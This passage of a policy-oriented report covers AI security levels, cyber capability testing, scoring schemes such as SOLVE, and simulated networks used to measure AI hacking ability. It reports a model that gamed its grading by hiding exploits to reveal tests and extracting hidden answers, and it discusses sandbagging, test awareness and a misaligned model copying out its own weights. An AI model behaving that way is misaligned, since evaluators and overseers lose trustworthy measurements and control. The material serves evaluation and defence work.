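Under the published rules, two models with the same abilities could face quite different security requirements, depending on who built them. DeepMind would aim for SL2, which should stop a lone professional with $10,000 but not a gang. OpenAI would choose controls that it considers appropriate. Anthropic's current table has no row for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the previous version covered. The EU Code's minimum goal covers insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, which is close to SL3.

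The company also decides whether its security has reached the level it chose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and advises the leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment and any deployment that depends on it. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve it (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). A Harvard law professor told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over whether to delay a model.

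Companies sometimes act against their commercial interest. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model for six weeks because its safeguards against misuse weren't good enough (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No row in the policy's table required the delay. Amodei also suggested that Congress could give CAISSI the power to decide when a pause is warranted, which would take that decision away from the companies. RAND has separately studied how other high-risk industries enforce security standards.

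### Objections to the scale

The security levels rest on expert opinion because nobody has a large record of attempted thefts of model weights, broken down by the attacker's budget, and the agencies that know most about state hacking don't publish what they can do. Experts also disagree about the highest levels. Some think a well-designed facility could probably hold off even a major state for a couple of years, while others doubt that anyone can protect weights in daily use for that long against a determined state.

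Defenders of RAND's levels can reply that every security requirement involves a guess about the attacker, and that RAND at least states its guess. A critic can dispute "up to $1 million and ten people" and an assessor can work with it, unlike "proportionate protections". RAND also presents its later levels for algorithmic insights as the protection an organisation would probably need if it wanted to stop a given attacker, and leaves others to choose the attacker. These points defend the scale, but they don't help a company choose between SL2 and SL4.

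The estimates may also go out of date quickly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. A gang of ten with a strong hacking model might then do what took a state agency 100 people in 2024. The gang would still rank third in the table, so a company that built its defences to SL3 could be underprotected. Someone would have to redo the 190 judgements regularly.

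Practical experience is most limited at the highest levels, where the stakes are greatest. A frontier laboratory could afford a realistic test of SL3, since it would mean hiring ten skilled attackers for a few months. A test of SL4 would need 100 people for a year, some of whom would have to bribe staff or intercept communications as a state would. A full test of SL5 would cost up to $1 billion and could take longer than the model's commercial life. In practice, assessors can test parts of the defence and inspect the rest, so a claim to have reached SL5 would still rest mostly on expert judgement.

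Some of the parts don't exist yet either. The SL5 Task Force lists as an open question whether chips that meet its hardware requirements will be available in time. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the computer's main processor, and manufacturers don't design commercial chips to resist physical attacks (SL5 Task Force). Current designs also lack a way to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. If nobody can secure fast network links between sites, staff would have to carry large files on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several data centres. The task force proposes starting with what takes longest and revising the rest as the technology develops. That is reasonable for planning, but it means a standard can't yet require SL5 as a condition of release.

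The scale also covers less than its name suggests, because it ranks only protection against theft. A company could reach SL5, so that not even a foreign state could steal its weights, and still sell a coding agent that breaks into a hospital's computers when a customer asks it to. The agent would be using the connection the company built for its customers, so the attack would require no theft of the weights.

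The task force has begun to close part of this gap. It treats a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider, which might sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside machine. Many defences work against both human insiders and models. Slow outbound links make it harder for either a bribed engineer or a model to copy out the weights, and two-person approval works against both as long as the model can't forge the approvals. These measures protect the laboratory but have little effect on what an agent does on a customer's network with passwords the customer has given it.

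## Capability tests: measuring what a model could do in an attack

A coding agent needs stricter security requirements if the model behind it could break into a corporate network. A capability test can help show whether it could, but the result depends partly on how long the evaluator lets the model work, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success.

### How a test runs

Most cyber capability tests use capture-the-flag tasks, a format from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a random string, the flag, where only an intruder could read it. To test the model behind the coding agent, an evaluator might build a small web shop with a flaw in its login page and put the flag in a file on the server.

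The evaluator then connects the model to a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the test machine, returns the output and keeps a log. Irregular gives the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for tools such as a command line. The model must find the flag within a limited number of interactions. It might list the services running on the server, try some malformed logins, notice a database error and write a short program that exploits it. Irregular counts the run as a success if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or its answer. Nobody could guess the flag, so the evaluator doesn't need an expert to judge whether the break-in worked. Unfinished attacks don't count as successes, which matters because models often mention the right technique and then abandon it.

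Since a model behaves differently from run to run, the evaluator repeats the task. If the model finds the flag in 3 runs out of 10, the evaluator could report a success rate of 30%, or the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is 97% if the true rate is 30% (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). The 97% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the 30% figure for one who will be locked out after one failure.

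Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. NIST has proposed statistical models that often measure such uncertainty more precisely, and illustrated them with results from 22 AI models on three general benchmarks. None of these benchmarks tests hacking, where large samples are expensive because the runs are long.

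### Vulnerabilities, evasion and networks

Irregular's cyber tests include three main types. In vulnerability research, the model must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Irregular closes off other ways in, such as logging in with stolen credentials, so that the test measures only that skill. In evasion tests, the model must complete a task without triggering monitoring software. In network attack simulations, it must work across several machines to reach an objective, which requires it to explore, plan and react to what it finds.

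A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. The thief who reached the online shop's payment records through its build server used a password that was already there, so a test of finding vulnerabilities would not have measured that ability. A model that finds obscure flaws but triggers every alarm would be more dangerous to the shop, where nobody reads the logs promptly, than to a bank with a team watching its logs.

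*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses capture-the-flag tasks to estimate uplift, the help a model gives a human attacker, and longer attacks to estimate what the model can do alone. Separating the two is useful for a release decision. A model that loses track of its plan in a simulated network may still be dangerous if it solves single tasks well, because a criminal can do the planning.

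### Scoring difficulty with SOLVE

Knowing that a model solved 12 out of 20 tasks means little unless we also know how hard the tasks were. Competition organisers label their tasks easy or hard, but a task labelled "hard" in one competition may be labelled "medium" in another. Solving times are also an unreliable measure of difficulty, since a strong team may start a task late. Holding a competition for every new task also costs too much.

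Irregular's SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) measures how difficult a security task is. *Introducing SOLVE* explains that an assessor who already knows the solution rates four things from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to read, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard the exploit is to write, and how much specialist knowledge the task requires. A formula combines the ratings into a total that stays close to the highest one. A newcomer to security research should manage a task that scores below 4, an experienced researcher one below 7, and an expert one below 9. Tasks that score 9 or above usually require top skills.

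SOLVE doesn't cover attacks on networks, so Irregular extended it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* splits an attack into steps and rates each step on five capabilities: reconnaissance, vulnerability research, exploit development, social engineering (tricking people) and operational security (staying hidden). If *c*₁ to *c*₅ are the five ratings, then

step score = ln(e^*c*₁ + e^*c*₂ + e^*c*₃ + e^*c*₄ + e^*c*₅ − 4).

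A capability that the step doesn't require is rated 0 and adds 1 to the sum, since e^0 = 1. Subtracting 4 cancels these contributions, so a step that needs only one capability keeps that capability's rating.

The build-server theft is one example, and its ratings here are illustrative. The model is allowed to write to a branch of the shop's code and must obtain the payment records.

- It first has to discover that the build server runs code from any branch and holds the database password. Irregular's guidelines give a 3 for the breadth of a search through one machine's settings and scheduled jobs for stored credentials. Suppose the assessor also gives 3 for the other two parts of the reconnaissance rating, and 2 for staying hidden. The step score is ln(e^3 + e^2 + 3 − 4) = ln 26.5 ≈ 3.3.
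- It then has to write a test that copies the records out past the shop's monitoring. With 4 for exploit development and 3 for staying hidden, the step score is ln(e^4 + e^3 + 3 − 4) = ln 73.7 ≈ 4.3.

The same formula combines the two steps: ln(26.5 + 73.7 − 1) ≈ 4.6. Irregular then rates planning and coordination across the whole attack and adds one-fifth of that rating to the score. A rating of 2 would add 0.4 and bring the total to 5.0, within reach of an experienced researcher.

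The formula also gives a long attack a higher score than any of its steps. Irregular scored a ten-step scenario based on the methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, so a newcomer should manage each step on its own, but the whole scenario scored 5.4. The total alone doesn't show whether an attack contains one difficult step or ten easy ones, so Irregular also reports the score for each step.

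To check SOLVE against human results, Irregular scored 16 tasks from the 2023 DownUnderCTF, an Australian competition. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each task and 72% of the variation in how soon the first team did (both on logarithmic scales). That is a good result, given that those two measures account for only 88% of each other's variation. But Irregular picked the tasks itself, and because they all came from one competition, the exercise didn't test whether scores are comparable between sources, which is the main advantage Irregular claims over ordinary labels. The exercise also involved only human teams, and Irregular acknowledges that a task's difficulty may differ between people and models.

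According to Irregular, leading laboratories have used SOLVE for about 18 months, and SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic used it to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4. Assessors have to know the flaw in a task to rate it, so they can't use SOLVE for tasks that require finding a flaw nobody knows about, which is the ability defenders have most to fear in a model.

### What two laboratories have to agree on

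Cybench is a public set of capture-the-flag tasks from Stanford. Liu and colleagues found that models consistently failed its harder tasks, but according to Irregular, frontier models now solve practically all of Cybench. The two may have tested different models, but different budgets, prompts or numbers of attempts could also explain the disagreement. The headline results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

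Government institutes have begun to write down common practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. The network's members, nine countries and the European Union, reached what NIST called a preliminary consensus at a meeting with industry in December 2025. The network's guidance does not cover tests of agents, which need further rules, but says many of the same practices apply to them.

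For a cyber test, the protocol would need to settle at least these choices.

| Choice | What to fix and report | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and who is running it | A compressed copy of the same model may perform worse |
| Safeguards | On or off, and any attempts to get round them | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and settings, including those the evaluator tried and dropped | The laboratory that tries harder seems to have the more dangerous model |
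| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money | The longest tasks end before the model can finish |
| Attempts | Number of runs, and how they combine into a score | One laboratory reports 30% and another 97% for the same ability |
| Human baseline | Who did the tasks, with what experience and tools | An "eight-hour task" may take a specialist one hour |
| Cheating | Definition, method of detection and effect on the score | One laboratory's success is another's failure |

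The International Network wants the same scoring rules for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to learn the most a model can do. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly on another, so identical wording can be unfair. Laboratories need to match the effort they put into finding a good prompt, which is harder to specify than wording.

That effort can also go too far. If an evaluator adjusts her prompts until the model does well on 100 tasks, her final score partly reflects those adjustments. The International Network therefore recommends using two to five tasks for first experiments, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% only once, for the reported result. The drawback is that the final sample is small. On 25 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

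### How much the budget matters

The budget has an especially large effect on hacking tasks. Evaluators usually state the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual on some of their private tasks. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

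UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work and explained why a token limit distorts the result. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed limit therefore first cuts off the longest tasks, which matter most for a serious attack. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, the figure was about 14 hours. If a company had promised extra protection for any model that could handle an eight-hour attack, the evaluator's choice of token limit would have decided whether the promise applied.

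An attacker could realistically afford to use 50 million tokens, since UK AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. An evaluator could run 100 tasks ten times each for around $10,000 at the average price.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If ten runs cost $100 and two succeed, each success costs $50. This figure tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already failed. The low point is a sensible estimate of what an attack would cost a profit-seeking gang. That limit may be too low for judging the threat from a state, which would pay more to reach a particular target.

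Publishing the whole curve of success against budget would be better, as both UK AISI and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommend. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. Even a flat curve can mislead, because the harness may be holding the model back. A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so UK AISI gave its agents a tool that condensed their earlier work. Without a similar tool, an agent might forget what it had already tried and gain little from a bigger budget.

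### METR's three readings of one model

In June 2026, METR used its suite of software tasks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

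The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

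| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts one task ten times, with three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the evaluator drops them and uses the other six runs. METR's estimates differ much more, by a factor of about 24, because the rule for counting cheats affects which long tasks the model seems able to do. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data for several of those tasks.

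None of the three rules is satisfactory. Counting cheats as failures underestimates a model that could have done the work honestly but took a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for programming it never did. Discarding them assumes that the remaining runs are typical.

Hacking tests have a further complication, because breaking into the grading system takes some of the skills the test is supposed to measure. If the model behind the coding agent ignored the web shop and stole the flag from the harness, METR's usual rule would record a failure, even though the model had broken into the harness. A cyber evaluator should keep the score for legitimate solutions separate and also report what the model exploited and how hard that was. METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement.

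### Saturated, leaked and faulty tests

Even with a perfect protocol, evaluators can run out of tasks hard enough to measure what models can do. Irregular reports that models took about two years to go from single-digit success rates to practically 100% on the cyber benchmark Cybench, and that most models went from low single digits to saturation on CyberGym, another cyber benchmark, in 18 months. AISI found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the suite couldn't measure how much more the models could do.

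A saturated test still shows that a model can do at least what the tasks require, which may be enough to trigger a company's safeguards. It can't show that one model is safer than another, or that a model lacks more dangerous capabilities. The usual remedy, writing harder tasks and longer scenarios, works, but the history of CyberGym suggests that a new set may be saturated in less than two years.

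Test results can also be distorted by contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the solutions in training. Competitors often publish their solutions to capture-the-flag tasks, and a model may reproduce one without being able to work it out. Irregular therefore writes most of its tasks itself and keeps them private. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, though PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says the programme will begin with models that interpret images. The International Network also recommends private tasks but gives no figures for how much they help. Evaluators could estimate this by comparing a model's results on old public tasks and new private ones with the same SOLVE scores. Much better results on the public tasks would suggest that the model had memorised solutions.

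Keeping test tasks private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers also has to send the tasks there, so they stay private only if the developer never trains on them.

Mistakes in tasks can lower scores, as when a missing file makes a task impossible, or raise them, as when a solution left in the wrong folder makes it trivial. The International Network advises evaluators to start with small trial runs and read the transcripts, especially of failed runs. If there are too many to read, another model can scan them, but people should check a sample of its verdicts. METR's experience is evidence that such checks catch at least some cheating, but it doesn't show how much they miss, since METR could only report what it detected.

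### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. In a capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A developer that saw only the low score might release the model with too few safeguards.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for remarks about the test, and the International Network asks them to report any they find. But a model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the International Network describes measuring such unspoken awareness as an open research problem. Making tasks more realistic should remove some of the clues that reveal a test, though evaluators can't easily tell whether any remain.

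METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol often reason about its test environment. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had not trained the model on that reasoning in ways that might teach it to hide its intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable but hard for a developer to resolve, since a well-behaved model and a skilful deceiver could produce the same transcripts.

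### From a score to a release decision

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. If the model behind the coding agent breaks into the test shop without cheating, and the solution wasn't in its training data, then it can carry out that kind of attack, and the company has to assume a customer could ask for it. A low score might only mean that the evaluator left the safeguards on, stopped the runs too early or wrote poor prompts. Before a company relies on a low score to justify lighter security, it should show that more budget and effort no longer raised the score.

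How much a high score matters also depends on who will use the model. Irregular suggests reading a SOLVE+ score as an estimate of uplift. A model that can complete an attack rated 5.0 gives a newcomer the abilities of an experienced researcher, but adds little for an expert beyond speed and scale. A threat model focused on amateurs could therefore justify strict safeguards at a score where the model would hardly change the threat from a state.

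The decision often depends on evidence from outside the test. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own estimates were too unreliable to support this conclusion, so it relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well have been right, but a developer with three estimates between 11 and 270 hours and a product ready to sell has an incentive to prefer the lowest.

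Preregistration would remove some of that freedom. Before anyone runs the model, the evaluator and the company would agree on the budget, the number of attempts, how to treat cheating and the score that triggers stricter safeguards. The International Network calls this best practice for AI evaluations. A company that had agreed to act on the highest credible estimate couldn't switch to the lowest after seeing the results, though preregistration wouldn't have made METR's estimates more precise.

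## Simulated networks: testing AI systems in realistic environments

Evaluators build cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which they can stage an attack and measure how far it gets. Cyber ranges test in combination the skills that most capture-the-flag tasks test one at a time. A model that can break into a web shop through its login page may still fail to get further into the network. To do that, it has to work out what the other machines are for, find a password on one that opens another, and remember hours later why that password mattered.

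### How evaluators build a range

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what the model behind the coding agent could do to a business like the online shop. She might copy the shop's network onto her own hardware, with a web server, a build server, a payments database and a dozen staff computers. She would create staff accounts, leave at least one route from the web server to the payment records, and tell the model to get those records.

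| Component | What it adds to realism | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts (the machines) | The model has to find out which machines exist and which can reach which | Computing power, and a full reset after every attempt |
| Accounts | A stolen password can open other machines | Time to invent staff, permissions and believable files |
| Services | Real web shops, wikis and mail servers behave in ways a mock-up doesn't | Installation, licences and upkeep |
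| Planted weaknesses | The network has flaws like those of a badly run company | Expert time to design a route and check for accidental shortcuts |
| Background activity | An intruder can hide among staff or trick them, and defenders get false alarms | Scripts or AI-simulated staff that run throughout |
| Defenders | Noise and delay have consequences | Security software, and people or AI agents for every attempt |
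| Goal | The model has a reason to prefer some machines to others | Little, though a vague goal makes it hard to say when the model has overstepped |
| Proof of each stage | None, but the evaluator can tell a near miss from a complete failure | Checks on each machine that the model can't fake |

The cost of a simulated network depends heavily on how faithfully it copies real machines. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ran eight networks with 156 machines on a single large server. Each machine was a container, an isolated package of software that shares the server's operating system. Containers are easy to reset, but Linux containers can't stand in for the Windows systems that manage staff accounts in many offices, and the team did not test attacks on those systems. It is harder to save on labour. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped to build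 the benchmark.

Renting a range saves that labour, but technical faults can cut tests short. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) describes ten attempts by one model on a commercial training network, eight of which ended early because connections dropped or software froze. An evaluator who counted those eight as failures would badly underrate the model.

In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues told each model to leave a small marker file on every machine it took over, as proof of progress. If a task required full control of a machine, the file had to go in a folder that only an administrator can write to. In separate web application tasks, a model that claimed to have got into a database had to produce a random string stored there. The checking software then compared the web address the model had used with the one in the answer key, so a model got no credit for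 finding a different flaw of the same type. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks may miss partial progress or a legitimate route that nobody anticipated.

### The Last Ones

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, from reconnaissance to full network takeover. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a person would need an estimated 20 hours to complete all the steps. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

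In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

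Counting steps gives the evaluator far more information than counting completed attacks. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack but never completed it, so counting completions gives it the same score as models that barely started. But the steps differ in difficulty, so 22 steps isn't necessarily twice the achievement of 11. UK AISI also marks milestones along the attack. The ninth and last is full control of the network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

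Each attempt by the strongest models could use up to 100 million tokens, and they were still making progress when they reached that limit. UK AISI ran Opus 4.6 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview ten times each at that limit, but ran several older models only five times and stopped GPT-4o at 10 million tokens. This unequal testing can't explain the wide gap between old and new models, but it makes smaller differences hard to interpret.

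Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

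Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces some of the public disagreement over Mythos to differences between its two versions. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the later version, which went to the outside organisations with access, was much stronger. A security standard should therefore require test results from the version that customers will receive. Otherwise a developer could pass with an early checkpoint and then release a considerably more capable version.

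### What ten attempts can support

A Wilson interval shows how wide a range of true success rates fits such a small number of attempts. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 out of 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 out of 10, it comes to (0.792 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The range given earlier for 3 out of 10, 7% to 65%, is wider because it comes from a more cautious method.

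The two intervals overlap considerably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is up to four billion tokens per version. The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but its three extra successes on The Last Ones are weak evidence of that.

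Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, because one clean success proves it. Even at a true success rate of 11%, an attacker who could make twenty independent attempts unnoticed would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

The other source of uncertainty is that The Last Ones is a single network. More attempts would measure more precisely how often a model solves that network, but not how well it would do on others. Across the eight networks in AgentCyberRange, the best models took over nearly everything in some and got no further than the entrance in others. With a limited budget, an evaluator who wants to know about networks in general would usually learn more from five attempts on each of eight networks than from forty attempts on one.

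### Networks with harmless machines

Most machines on a real network are no use to an intruder. Many tests include only machines with flaws, so they don't measure how well a model can pick out the machines worth investigating.

PACEbench was designed to correct this. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a different team from AgentCyberRange's, expanded it to 32 environments in February 2026 and tested ten models. A model passed an environment if it retrieved the hidden flag in at least one of five attempts. These are the results for the two highest-scoring models.

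| Setting | Environments | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vulnerable machine | 17 | 59% | 41% |
| Several machines, usually with harmless ones among them | 7 | 37% | 37% |
| Machines that the model must reach one after another | 5 | 13% | 7% |
| A vulnerable application behind a firewall | 3 | 33% | 33% |

The overall score weights the four settings at 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335, GPT-5.2 scored 0.280 and, at the low end, Grok-4 scored 0.012. Models often failed to exploit a flaw when the vulnerable machine was among harmless ones, even if they could exploit the same flaw on its own.

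The firewall result is uncertain. Liu and colleagues state in their discussion that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their results table lists one success each for three models. If the discussion is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total falls to about 0.27. Either way, three environments are too few to support a finding about defended targets, since a single success moves a model's score from 0% to 33%.

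No model finished the hardest chain, which ran through three flaws in two connected networks, and the Shanghai team concluded in February that this kind of planning was beyond current AI. The team had tested models from January 2026 or earlier. By April, Mythos Preview was completing a 32-step attack, so an assessor who still relied on the February conclusion in the summer would have badly underestimated what AI systems could do.

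In AgentCyberRange (June 2026), only 43 of the 156 machines lie on a route to the goal, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each model had 500 steps and two hours per network. These are the average success rates over three attempts, in the web tasks and on the networks.

| Model | Web applications, no hints | Networks, no hints | Networks, detailed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
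| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The detailed hints were a map of the network and a list of its weaknesses. The map alone hardly helped, so the models seem to struggle to recognise which machines are worth attacking and to connect one success to the next. They spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. In one network, they took over a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that led further in. A criminal who already knows the target could supply much of what the models lacked, so the results with hints are more relevant to uplift, and the results without hints are more relevant to what a model can do alone.

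Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts, which Liu and colleagues excluded from its success rates. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but someone deciding whether to release Opus 4.7 as a product would want to count these attempts, because the safeguards are supposed to produce refusals.

### Adding a defender

Some of the AgentCyberRange networks are defended by antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that raise an alarm when anyone touches them) or an AI agent that watches for suspicious activity. When the antivirus software deleted a file the models had planted, they could alter the file and get back in. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, and at a company with a security team those alarms might have ended the attack.

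Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested defenders more directly by having Claude Opus 4.6 attack two small networks for an hour, first with no defenders and then with AI agents that could change settings, block connections and reset passwords. The attacker's score was the number of flags it captured.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender in control of every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
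| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine made little difference because the attacker bypassed it, but a defender that controlled the whole network stopped the attack completely. Running that defender on the larger network cost only $1.31.

On the larger network, however, the successful defenders blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. At the online shop, that would have kept out all the customers as well as the thief. The Shanghai team avoided this problem in a separate exercise, in which one AI agent attacked a web application and another repaired it. They counted a repair as a true success only if the attack failed and the application still worked. Any range with defenders needs a similar rule, because otherwise the best defence will be to disconnect everything.

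Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two larger networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies them to armies and governments. On a simulated company network with no defender, the attacker took just over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. Against a defender running the same model, it took 12 hours to gain control of 6 machines, but it still obtained the password data for every staff account. The defender had changed the important passwords but left the monitoring system, which had a record of the new ones, unsecured. On the other network, which represented a hospital group and a government agency, the defender detected the attack after 32 minutes, shut it out 16 minutes later and lost no machines.

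The headline result of these experiments, that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, leaves out the defences that failed. On the six-machine network, the attacker captured 67% of the flags against a defender on one machine. When a smaller model defended the company network, it changed no passwords and locked itself out after four hours, and the attacker took the same 11 machines as before.

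The team also appears to have run each defended setting only once. By the Wilson formula, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21%. Still, the complete shutdowns occurred on both small networks and with two defending models, so they were probably not all luck. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, and a firm that sells cyber ranges has an interest in concluding that evaluators need new ones.

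One proposal is to build AI defenders into cyber ranges permanently. Attackers and defenders would improve together, so the test would never become too easy. But this would complicate setting a security standard, because an attacker that succeeds 30% of the time against a 2028 defender would be much more capable than one that does so against a 2026 defender. A 30% threshold would therefore become harder to reach over time, without anyone deciding to raise it. Evaluators could avoid this by testing every new model against an unchanged reference defender as well as the latest one.

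### How far the results carry over to real networks

AISI concludes from its April result that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access. AISI can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because its test ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms.

The missing alarms probably matter a great deal for a bank. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it was noisy. On the simulated company network, it made more than 6,000 login attempts, which any competent monitoring team would notice. The defender noticed after about two hours but still lost the staff accounts, so detection helps only if someone acts on it quickly and correctly.

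An evaluator can get some idea of whether defenders would stop an attack without paying for live defenders. She can install ordinary monitoring software on the range, set it to record activity without blocking it, and note the step at which it first raises an alarm. If the alarm usually comes at step 4 and the model gets the payment records at step 30, a company that responds within an hour has a good chance of stopping the attack. An alarm at step 29 would come too late for the monitoring to protect the company from this model.

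Critics also point out that evaluators plant the weaknesses in a range. Many of these flaws have been public for years, so they may have appeared in the model's training data, and a real company may have fixed them. This objection is weaker for the latest models. In the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found a flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, that the people who built the benchmark didn't know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of tasks on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14% of the easy tasks, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed 63%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that during a test on recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

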